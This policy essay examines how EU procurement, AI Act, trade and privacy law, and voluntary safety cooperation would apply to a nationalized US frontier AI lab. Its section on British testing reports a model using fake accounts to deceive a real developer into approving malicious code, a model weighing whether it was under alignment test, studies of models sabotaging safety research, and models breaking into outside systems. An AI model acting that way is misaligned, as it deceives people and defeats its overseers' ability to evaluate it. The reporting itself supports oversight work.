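Most allies will never build a frontier lab and will keep buying AI from foreign ones. Suppose the US government owns every share of a frontier developer and put $10 billion of new capital into it last year. The German health ministry invites bids for a five-year AI contract, and the developer offers its model for €300 million. No EU law forbids the sale merely because a foreign state owns the seller. But state ownership changes how several laws apply, and their application often depends on whether the developer is still a company or has become a government agency.

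### Subsidies behind the bid

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2560* (2022), usually called the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, lets the European Commission act against foreign government money that distorts competition in the EU. It covers both private and state-controlled companies. A bidder for a public contract must report foreign government money before the award if the contract is worth at least €250 million and the bidder has received at least €4 million from any one foreign government in the past three years.

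Private labs could easily meet the second condition too, because the €4 million threshold counts ordinary payments for goods and services. A lab with a large Pentagon contract would have to report it. The contract value is the more important filter, since few ministries spend €250 million on a single AI contract. The Commission can still demand a report on a smaller contract if it suspects a subsidy.

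Money from a government is a subsidy only if it favours particular companies or industries and gives them better terms than the market would have. The terms of a capital injection are usually compared with those a private investor would have accepted. If private investors would have wanted a return of 15% a year and the US government accepted 5%, the subsidy on the $10 billion would be worth roughly $1 billion a year to the developer. If private funds had bought shares on the same terms as the government, there might be no subsidy.

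The Commission must also connect the subsidy to the bid. According to Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on Foreign Subsidies Regulation*, the Commission first asks whether the company used the subsidy to prepare its offer, then whether the offer is unduly advantageous, and finally whether the advantage comes from the subsidy. If the next-lowest bid were €420 million, the American developer could defend its price by showing that its model needed fewer chips. But Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Foreign Subsidies Regulation* describes a low threshold for harm, since a potential negative effect on competition is enough.

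If a company does not provide the information needed to judge whether it received a benefit, the Commission may assume that it did. A state-owned lab with classified accounts could therefore lose the contract even if nobody proved that its price was unfair.

An investigation can take up to 130 working days, or about six months, and the ministry cannot award the contract to the developer in the meantime. A developer could release two new versions of its model in that time if it matched the pace at which Anthropic updated Mythos 5 in 2026. When the investigation ends, the Commission can accept commitments from the developer or prohibit the award.

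Two exceptions could matter a great deal for frontier AI. Defence contracts need no advance report. If only one company can supply what the ministry needs, that company must still inform the Commission, but the Commission does not investigate before the award. A state-owned lab with a model that nobody else could match might therefore face less scrutiny than one with several close competitors.

The Commission has used these powers sparingly. In January 2026, Cleary Gottlieb's *The Commission Publishes its Guidelines on the EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation* found no final decisions penalizing a subsidy in a procurement case or in an investigation the Commission started on its own initiative. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *EU Foreign Subsidies Report Offers Chance To Take Stock* call the low intervention rates reassuring. But a count of final decisions leaves out companies that withdrew before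 a decision. In 2024, a subsidiary of CRRC, China's state-owned train maker, withdrew from a Bulgarian tender weeks after the Commission opened an in-depth investigation.

Cleary Gottlieb counted only two in-depth merger reviews, both involving state-controlled buyers from the United Arab Emirates: the telecoms company e& and the oil company ADNOC. The Commission objected that both had an unlimited state guarantee, which let them borrow and bid as if they could never fail. Both promised to submit to ordinary bankruptcy law, and the deals went ahead. An American state-owned company could make the same promise, but a government agency hardly could.

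### What world trade law leaves out

The World Trade Organization (WTO) would offer the losing bidders little help. Its subsidy agreement covers only goods, and access to a model over the internet is almost certainly a service. Its services agreement only commits members to negotiate about subsidies, and they have never concluded those negotiations. The EU gave this gap as one of its reasons for writing its own regulation.

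The WTO agreement might still apply to what the developer sold at home. If it supplied cheap AI to an American carmaker, the discount could count as a subsidy to the cars, and the EU could put an extra duty on them if they harmed European carmakers. Much would depend on whether the developer was a "public body", whose discounts count as government support.

In a dispute over its duties on Chinese goods, the US government argued that majority state ownership was enough to make a company a public body. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in 2011. *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011), a post on a trade law blog, explains that a public body must have authority to perform a government function. The Appellate Body accepted that China's state-owned banks met this test because they lent in line with government policy, but it would not assume the same about state-owned manufacturers.

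By that standard, a state-owned lab would probably be a public body if officials used it to supply favoured industries, but probably not if it sold to anyone at market prices. Proving it could be difficult, because WTO members often fail to report their subsidies as required. According to the WTO's *Transparency remains core priority in work of subsidies committee* (2026), the committee's chair expressed serious concern in October about how few members comply. A ruling would also be hard to enforce, since a losing government can block a case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has had no members since 2020.

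### What the EU's AI Act would require

The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. In the text as amended in July 2026, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a "provider" can be a company or a public authority or agency. So turning the developer into a government department would not take it outside the law.

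The exclusion for military AI covers only systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the German health ministry's system would not qualify even if the Pentagon used the same model. The exclusion also mentions only AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the general-purpose models inside them.

A separate exclusion covers foreign public authorities only when they use AI under agreements on law enforcement or judicial cooperation with the EU or its members, and only if there are adequate safeguards for people's rights. It might cover an American agency that used AI to help German police trace a suspect, but it would not cover one that sold a model to a hospital.

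A state might avoid the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models by giving a model to another government. Those duties begin when a developer supplies a model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. If the US government gave Germany a model under a treaty, it could argue that this was diplomacy rather than commerce. That argument would be weaker for a finished AI system, because the Act also covers systems that a provider supplies directly to a user for first use.

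The EU AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model reaches the market. A secret American project that sold nothing in Europe would be almost entirely beyond the reach of European regulators, however dangerous its models were. They would have the most influence over a state-owned lab that sold its models commercially in Europe.

For the model it offered in Germany, the developer would have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It would also need a representative in the EU. If a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, as any frontier model would be, its developer must also test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

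The ministry's own use could bring in other rules. If it used the model to decide who qualified for public benefits, for example, the system would count as high-risk, though the 2026 amendments postponed most of the duties for such systems to December 2027. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) reports that the Commission's AI Office now has exclusive responsibility for overseeing systems in which one developer makes both the model and the finished product, so that developer would deal mainly with one regulator.

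### Inspecting a classified model

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents about a general-purpose model, test the model, ask for its source code and appoint outside experts to help. If a developer does not fix a serious risk, the Commission can order the model off the EU market.

None of this would give European inspectors access to a laboratory in the United States. Under a 2007 agreement between the EU and the United States on protecting shared classified information, inspectors with security clearance could lawfully see secret material, but neither side is obliged to share it. If American officials refused, the Commission's main recourse would be to keep the model out of Europe.

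The developer could avoid much of the conflict by selling an unclassified version. The AI Office would need to examine only that version, and German hospitals would probably not need the abilities that the US military had removed. Classified knowledge about an unclassified model would be a harder problem. A developer might know that its model had done alarmingly well on the US government's classified cyber test. European law could require the developer to assess the danger, but disclosing the score would be a crime in the United States. Private labs could face the same conflict, though they would at least have their own reasons to press for declassification.

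### Suing the owner and collecting a fine

Foreign states are generally immune from other countries' courts, but most countries make an exception for commercial dealings. In a 1963 German case, a company that had repaired the heating at the Iranian embassy sued Iran for payment. Germany's Constitutional Court allowed the claim because anybody can hire a heating engineer, and it held that the building's diplomatic purpose did not matter. By the same reasoning, the health ministry could sue the American developer over a faulty model, even if the US government had built it for reasons of state.

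Collecting a judgment against a state is harder than winning one. In 1977 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court barred a creditor who had won a judgment over unpaid rent from seizing a bank account that the Philippine embassy used for its running costs. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who won an arbitration award against Russia in 1998, spent years pursuing Russian state property in Germany and Sweden.

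A state-owned company would be an easier target than an agency because it has its own legal personality and assets. The German contract would provide some security, because the ministry would owe the company about €60 million a year and a court could direct part of that money to a creditor.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine companies that breach the rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A state-owned company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, but an agency with no sales could be fined at most €15 million. The EU's founding treaties make such fines enforceable only against persons "other than States", so an agency could argue that it was legally part of the United States and that nobody could force it to pay. American courts would be unlikely to help the Commission collect, because they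 generally do not enforce foreign penalties.

The power to withdraw a model from the European market would still work, because it does not depend on the US government paying anything. Withdrawal would deprive a commercial lab of its European customers, but it would matter much less to a military project that regarded European sales as a sideline.

### Sending patients' data to a government

The health ministry's requests would contain personal data, perhaps including patients' records. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, such data may leave the EU only if it remains well protected. The European Commission can declare that a country's protection is adequate, which lets data flow there freely. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) counted fifteen such countries as of 2024.

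Surveillance by American intelligence agencies has repeatedly complicated data transfers from the EU to the United States. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down arrangements that had allowed companies to send data there. In the second case, it found that US surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no effective way to challenge it. A third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, began in 2023. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025, and the claimant appealed.

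Only organizations under the authority of the US Federal Trade Commission or Department of Transportation can join the framework, so a government agency could not, and it is uncertain whether a state-owned company could. Other routes exist, such as standard contract terms, but a contract between a ministry and a developer does not bind the intelligence agencies of the developer's home country.

A takeover would also weaken a common answer to these worries, which is that a private processor can promise to resist improper demands from its government and may challenge them in court. If the government ran the processor, it would not need to make a demand. The ministry would have to rely on legal barriers inside the US government, which the next administration might remove.

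Transfers to a foreign government are still possible. In 2017 the Court of Justice rejected a draft agreement under which airlines would have sent passengers' details to Canadian authorities. But it accepted the general idea and set out what would make such an agreement lawful, including precise limits on use, independent supervision and rules on deletion. The GDPR also lets public bodies send data to each other under a binding agreement, a route that private labs cannot use. An American agency and a German ministry could therefore negotiate terms, although these would have to hold up in court.

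Keeping the data in Germany would be much simpler. A German operator could run the model on its own servers and hold the encryption keys, so the American developer would never see a patient's record. Storing the data on the developer's servers in Germany would not be enough, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order companies within their jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad.

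### When the state buys companies

European regulators might be able to review the takeover itself. EU merger law applies to lasting changes of control, even when the buyer is a government. In 2009 the European Commission approved the German rescue fund's acquisition of the bank Hypo Real Estate. A takeover of an American lab could also require approval under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation if the lab's European business had EU sales of at least €500 million and the companies involved had received more than €50 million from foreign governments over three years.

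A US president would be very unlikely to wait for the European Commission's permission to take over a lab in San Francisco during a security crisis. If the Commission objected, its practical power would mostly be over the lab's European subsidiaries and sales.

It would have more influence over what the developer bought afterwards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires every member state to screen certain foreign investments for security risks, including those in companies that research or develop certain AI technologies. The rules also cover purchases through a European subsidiary, according to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* (2026). They take full effect on 17 January 2028, according to Paul, Weiss' *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation* (2026).

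If a foreign government controls the buyer of a company in one of these sensitive fields, the country screening the deal must notify the other member states and the Commission, according to Paperjam's *Foreign investment screening*. State ownership does not automatically lead to rejection. The regulation's preamble lists golden shares and government funding among the possible signs of control. A lab that had given the US government special voting rights might therefore face this notification requirement even if private investors owned most of it.

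A state-owned lab would find it easier to open a new office or data centre in the EU than to buy a European company. EU law does not require prior approval for new offices or data centres, though individual countries may. A lab that wanted European researchers could open an office in Paris and hire them instead of buying the start-up where they worked.

European officials might treat several labs owned by the US government as one company if the labs answered to the same department. In 2016, when the European Commission reviewed a Chinese state-owned nuclear company's project with France's EDF, it counted the sales of China's state-owned energy companies together because it was not satisfied that they made decisions independently.

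### The restrictions on DeepSeek

Governments began restricting DeepSeek within days of its chatbot becoming popular in January 2025:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30 January** | Italy's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | The company had not explained how it handled the data |
| **4 February** | Australian government | Banned DeepSeek from federal government devices | National security |
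| **15 February** | South Korea's privacy regulator | Got the company to suspend new downloads | Sharing users' data without consent |
| **27 June** | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal | Transfers of data to China |
| **9 July** | Czech government | Banned its use in public administration | Possible access by the Chinese state |

DeepSeek was privately owned, and none of these governments had to show that the state owned it. They worried about where the data went and what Chinese law might force the company to do with it. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations to support the state's intelligence work. Formal nationalization might therefore add little to these governments' suspicion.

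The cases also differ in what the company could do about them. South Korea allowed new downloads again in late April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled data. But a company cannot repeal its home country's intelligence laws, so it has no similar way to satisfy a government that objects to them.

Most of these measures targeted the app or the online service rather than the underlying model. Microsoft made the same distinction. Its president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app, but the company offered one of DeepSeek's open-weight models on its own cloud. A state-owned American lab could benefit from this distinction if it released its weights, but not if it kept its models on US government servers.

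Opening a company to inspection does not always restore trust. In 2018 Kaspersky, a privately owned Russian cybersecurity company, began moving customers' data to Switzerland and invited governments to examine its source code. The US government still banned sales of its software in 2024, partly because the Russian government might influence the company.

### Would Europe treat an ally the same way?

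European privacy regulators have already treated American companies much as they treat Chinese ones. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States, and fined TikTok €530 million in 2025, mostly for transfers to China. Berlin's data protection commissioner complained that DeepSeek's users had no effective protection from the Chinese authorities. The EU's Court of Justice had made a very similar complaint about the United States in 2020.

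Security officials have been more forgiving of the United States, with some exceptions. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, the German government announced that it would end a contract with the US telecoms company Verizon, but Germany kept buying from other American technology companies. An ally's government can be both a surveillance risk and a military protector, and European ministers have usually decided that they could not act on the surveillance risk alone.

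Trade law also favours the American developer. The United States and the EU, but not China, belong to a WTO agreement that opens many government contracts to other members' suppliers. The agreement forbids members to disadvantage a locally established supplier because it is foreign-owned. It has a security exception, but to use it the German ministry would need a better argument than who owns the developer.

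Proposed EU procurement rules could make such arguments easier. In September 2026 the European Commission's *Commission proposes simpler and more strategic public procurement rules* announced a plan to give more weight to security and resilience, and to introduce a European preference that respects the EU's international commitments. Euronews' *European Commission proposes an EU preference in public contracts* (2026) describes the preference as clearly aimed at Chinese companies. But *Brussels procurement overhaul seen as targeting China* (Ma, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Euractiv report that the draft did not name China and would let buyers consider interference by any non-EU actor. A ministry that remembered losing access to Fable 5 could raise that concern about an American lab.

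There is a good argument that ordinary commercial conduct would still keep most markets open. The French state wholly owns EDF, which runs Britain's nuclear power stations. In 2001 American regulators let Deutsche Telekom, then majority-owned by the German state, buy the mobile company that became T-Mobile US. Deutsche Telekom first agreed to security conditions with the Justice Department and the FBI. State-backed AI models can also spread without much resistance. Chavez lists Singapore's SEA-LION and the United Arab Emirates' Falcon among government-supported models, and anyone can download them. Neither has met restrictions on the scale of those placed on DeepSeek, perhaps partly because neither is at the frontier.

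Friendly relations and good conduct are not always enough for a state-owned company to be accepted abroad. In 2006 DP World, a state-owned company from Dubai, bought a business that ran terminals at several American ports. The Bush administration had approved the deal, and the United Arab Emirates was a US military partner. But a House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal, and DP World agreed to sell the American terminals.

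The American developer would have a fair chance of winning the German contract if it published its accounts, charged prices that covered its costs, accepted European inspections and let a German operator run the model. A competitor would still bring up the June suspension, but the developer would have a strong answer because the German operator would have its own copy of the model.

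## Safety cooperation between developers and voluntary commitments

A hospital in Munich that buys an American model relies on safety checks it could not run itself. The developer tests the model, hears from rivals about new ways to abuse it, and usually lets a few outsiders try it before release. Companies do much of this voluntarily, so a government that took over a lab could stop the voluntary work without changing any law.

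### What companies promised in Seoul

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, they agreed to assess a model's risks at every stage of its life, decide in advance what level of risk would be unacceptable, and explain how they would stay below it. They agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also agreed to publish safety frameworks, which the hosts expected before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

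The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is one of the few safety texts that both American and Chinese developers have signed. Zhipu, a Beijing lab, was among the first 16 signatories. The list had grown to 20 by February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that the new signatories included Chinese firms such as MiniMax. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not on the list, although DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a similar set of Chinese commitments in December 2024.

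Companies have kept these promises unevenly. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks, including none of the Chinese signers. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that month and took about three weeks to publish a safety report on it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics were still citing that decision in November.

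*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on an earlier set of promises, from 2023. OpenAI did best with 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The scores reflect only what companies had disclosed, and a careful company might keep its security measures to itself. Even so, companies seem to have kept their promise to protect weights worst of all. A state owner would probably keep that promise better than the others, because governments have long experience of guarding secrets.

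### Who would inherit a promise

If the government bought a lab's shares, the lab's voluntary commitments would carry the same weight as before, because it would remain the same legal person. If the government instead moved the staff, chips and models into an agency, the commitments would remain with a company that no longer had any of these. The same would be true of Zhipu and MiniMax, which signed one of the few public texts that foreigners can hold Chinese labs to.

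A government that nationalizes a developer could adopt the developer's voluntary commitments as its own, and international law might then make them binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had to keep its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though it had never joined the treaty banning such tests. A statement by OpenAI cannot bind a country in this way. A government could still avoid being bound, because the Court looked for a clear intention to be bound, and government lawyers can word a statement so that it shows no such intention.

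Inside the United States, a takeover could weaken companies' safety commitments. As passed in 2025, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law made part of what companies had promised in Seoul a legal duty. But a US state generally cannot regulate the federal government without the consent of Congress, so a federal AI agency would probably be exempt.

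### Warnings between companies

American labs warn each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named six members in testimony to Congress in June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement on what to share, which the members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models, such as prompts that defeat their safeguards (jailbreaks); attempts to break into or manipulate models; and worrying new abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons.

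The Frontier Model Forum reports that members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It is hard to know how much each member contributes. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the agreement's full text is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone enforces it.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may cooperate most readily when they also share a commercial interest. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese companies that trained models on their outputs, according to *Frontier Model Forum*, an article that cites Bloomberg. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, so nationalizing an American member would not cut Chinese labs off from any cooperation there.

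A government that took over one member would have to decide what to tell the other five. It might tell them more than a competitor would, since it would have less market share to protect. But intelligence agencies want software flaws that nobody else knows about. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told the company in early 2017, only after losing control of the hacking tool that exploited it. That May, the WannaCry attack used the tool to spread through British hospitals.

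Governments can join developers' exchange of safety information without owning a lab. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse with companies to deal with software flaws, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also describes developers voluntarily briefing officials on new abilities or early test results, and asks for clearer legal protection for those who share such information.

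NIST, the US standards agency, has published material that distinguishes this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which typically goes one way, from a company to an authority, after something has gone wrong. A state owner could demand such reports from its own lab at any time, but foreign developers would hear about a danger only if officials chose to tell them. If a US government lab warned the French company Mistral, the warning would come from a foreign state, and the French government would probably expect to hear it first.

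### Testing a rival's model

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to help with clearly harmful requests, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Claude in much of the testing. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 answered more of them and made more mistakes.

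That same month, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety tests. The companies kept safety testing separate from the dispute only because both wanted to.

Rival labs are useful testers of each other's models because they look for different problems and have no reason to be lenient. Suppose each of four labs has an independent 40% chance of noticing a particular flaw in a new model. The chance that at least one notices it is 87% if all four test the model, but only 40% if they merge and a single team tests it. Real testers use similar methods, so a merger would reduce the chance of detection by less than this, but it would still reduce it.

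State ownership would not have to end this kind of testing. The US government owns both laboratories that design its nuclear warheads, Los Alamos and Livermore, and each reviews the other's work. A government could keep several AI labs separate so that they could review each other's work too, but it would give up the pooled computing power that makes a merger attractive.

### Foreign governments as testers

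Britain's AI Security Institute is probably the most important foreign tester of American models. It cannot block a release and depends on companies for access. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

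Testers with early access can examine material that customers never see. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public versions and internal security information. The company changed some of its defences because of what the researchers found.

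How much the testers see depends on the company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as assistants inside an AI lab. The testers could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

The institute also publishes its own failures. During one of its tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the institute had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. The institute's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including its decision to disable some safeguards for the test.

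Anthropic and the institute disagree publicly about why newer models behaved better. The models may have had better training, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The institute reported in December that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment test, which makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. If the US government owned Anthropic, the British government would be having this disagreement with its closest ally, about a system with military uses, and might prefer to keep it private.

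The institute's access to models became less certain in September 2026, although no developer had been nationalized. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and ITPro noted that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic launched three more models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep these models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The stated aim was to secure US systems first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

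By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. The institute then tested Mythos 5.2 before release. A private lab could have refused the request, at some risk to its relations with Washington, but a government lab would have had to obey. The reversal is still mildly encouraging for allies, because it suggests that American officials saw some value in British testing.

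Foreign governments need only the owner's consent to test models, whether the owner is a company or a state. British weapons scientists already discuss nuclear secrets with American colleagues under the 1958 agreement, so cleared British testers might keep their access to a state-owned lab. They would be much less likely to publish within six days, and Germany or South Korea might get no access.

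The institute also belongs to an international network of government testing bodies, with members from the United States, Japan and the EU but not China. Governments run the network, so it could continue after a nationalization, but its members would have less to compare if the best models became secret.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the text of which appears in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). In it, developers commit to disclosing their models' abilities and known risks, supporting outside evaluation "where appropriate", and building ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. All signers support sharing warnings about serious incidents, but promise only to explore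 whether a new mechanism for this would help.

The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch list from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and drops the Japanese company Sakana AI.

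The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. The criticism seems fair because the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and a developer can always argue that an outside test was not "appropriate".

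OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted commitments that the US government did not. If the government took over OpenAI and Anthropic, the Call would lose most of its signatories at the frontier unless the United States signed too. Private companies can disagree with the president about whether to sign, although Google and Meta did not sign either.

### Researchers, evaluators and secrecy

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

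The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had described the problem as the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders cannot judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared, but both sides at least argued their case in public.

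In a classified project, METR's staff would need security clearances even to be told a test result. US law lets employees of intelligence agencies take classified complaints to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but not to an outside evaluator.

Classification would also make it harder for labs to learn from each other's accidents. In 2026, AI models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems. Public statements about several of the incidents mentioned the same testing firm, Irregular, and ITPro identified the firm as the source of the configuration mistakes. If one of those labs had been a secret government project, the others might have taken longer to notice the pattern. Officials could still have warned the other labs privately, but only after deciding that the warning revealed nothing important.

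Many foreign researchers would have to leave. The June directive barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's best models for about two weeks. A classified project would exclude most of them permanently, because the US government normally grants security clearances only to citizens. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those with Chinese degrees have since become American citizens, so the figures overstate the loss.

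State ownership alone would not cause any of this. The National Institutes of Health, a US government agency, employs many foreign scientists and publishes most of what they find. An AI agency run the same way could keep its foreign staff and work openly with METR.

### What state control could add

Voluntary cooperation is fragile, which is a fair argument for nationalization. Companies can miss a deadline, rewrite a safety framework or skip a test, and outsiders can do little about it. A state owner could order its lab to follow the Seoul commitments and could dismiss any manager who refused.

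Governments can also bind private labs by law, as California and the EU have done. A government that ran the labs would have to regulate its own project. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and Congress abolished it in 1974 largely because the two roles conflicted.

A single owner could also end commercial secrecy between American labs. Google's safety team could see OpenAI's failed experiments, which OpenAI now has a commercial reason to withhold. Congress could encourage some of this sharing without a takeover by protecting companies that exchange AI safety research from antitrust suits, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Companies might still not want to help their competitors.

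State secrecy can be just as dangerous inside a project. In 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè visited the Manhattan Project's uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers handling enriched uranium in ways that could have set off a nuclear chain reaction. Military secrecy had kept them from learning about the danger, and Los Alamos had to send Richard Feynman to explain it.

The best argument for state control may be that governments can exchange safety methods with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks called permissive action links. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described American safety measures in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt similar ones. In 1971 the two governments agreed to keep improving their safeguards against accidental use and to notify each other immediately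 of any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. A 1994 agreement let American and Russian weapons scientists exchange unclassified work on warhead safety.

No private company could have arranged any of this. But the idea of putting a lock on a bomb reveals very little about the bomb, so it is easier to share than the details of the lock. After 2001, the US government considered giving Pakistan its locking technology. Some American officials feared that sharing it would reveal too much about American weapons, and Pakistani officials worried that it would contain hidden switches that could disable Pakistan's weapons. The United States sent training and security equipment instead.

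Some AI safety methods are safer to share with a rival government than others. American officials could safely explain to their Chinese counterparts how to test whether a model sabotages research, and private labs already publish such tests. A list of prompts that defeat a particular model's safeguards would help an attacker as much as a defender, so a government would be very reluctant to hand it to a rival.

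### Which cooperation needs private companies

| Form of cooperation | Does it need private companies? | What would be most likely to end it |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety promises like those made in Seoul** | No, a government can make its own | A new owner that never says which promises it accepts |
| **Warnings about flaws and threats** | No | Secrecy, or an intelligence agency that wants to use the flaw |
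| **Tests by rival labs** | No, but it needs separate labs | A merger |
| **Tests by foreign governments** | No, but it needs the owner's consent | Military secrecy |
| **Commitments that the home government rejects** | Yes | State command of the lab |
| **Exchange of secret safety methods with a rival state** | No, it needs governments | Fear of revealing too much |

A government could preserve more of this cooperation by taking over one lab and leaving the others private. The private labs could still sign declarations, employ foreigners and test the state lab's public models. But they might hesitate to publish unfavorable results about those models, because the government would also have the power to restrict their own.
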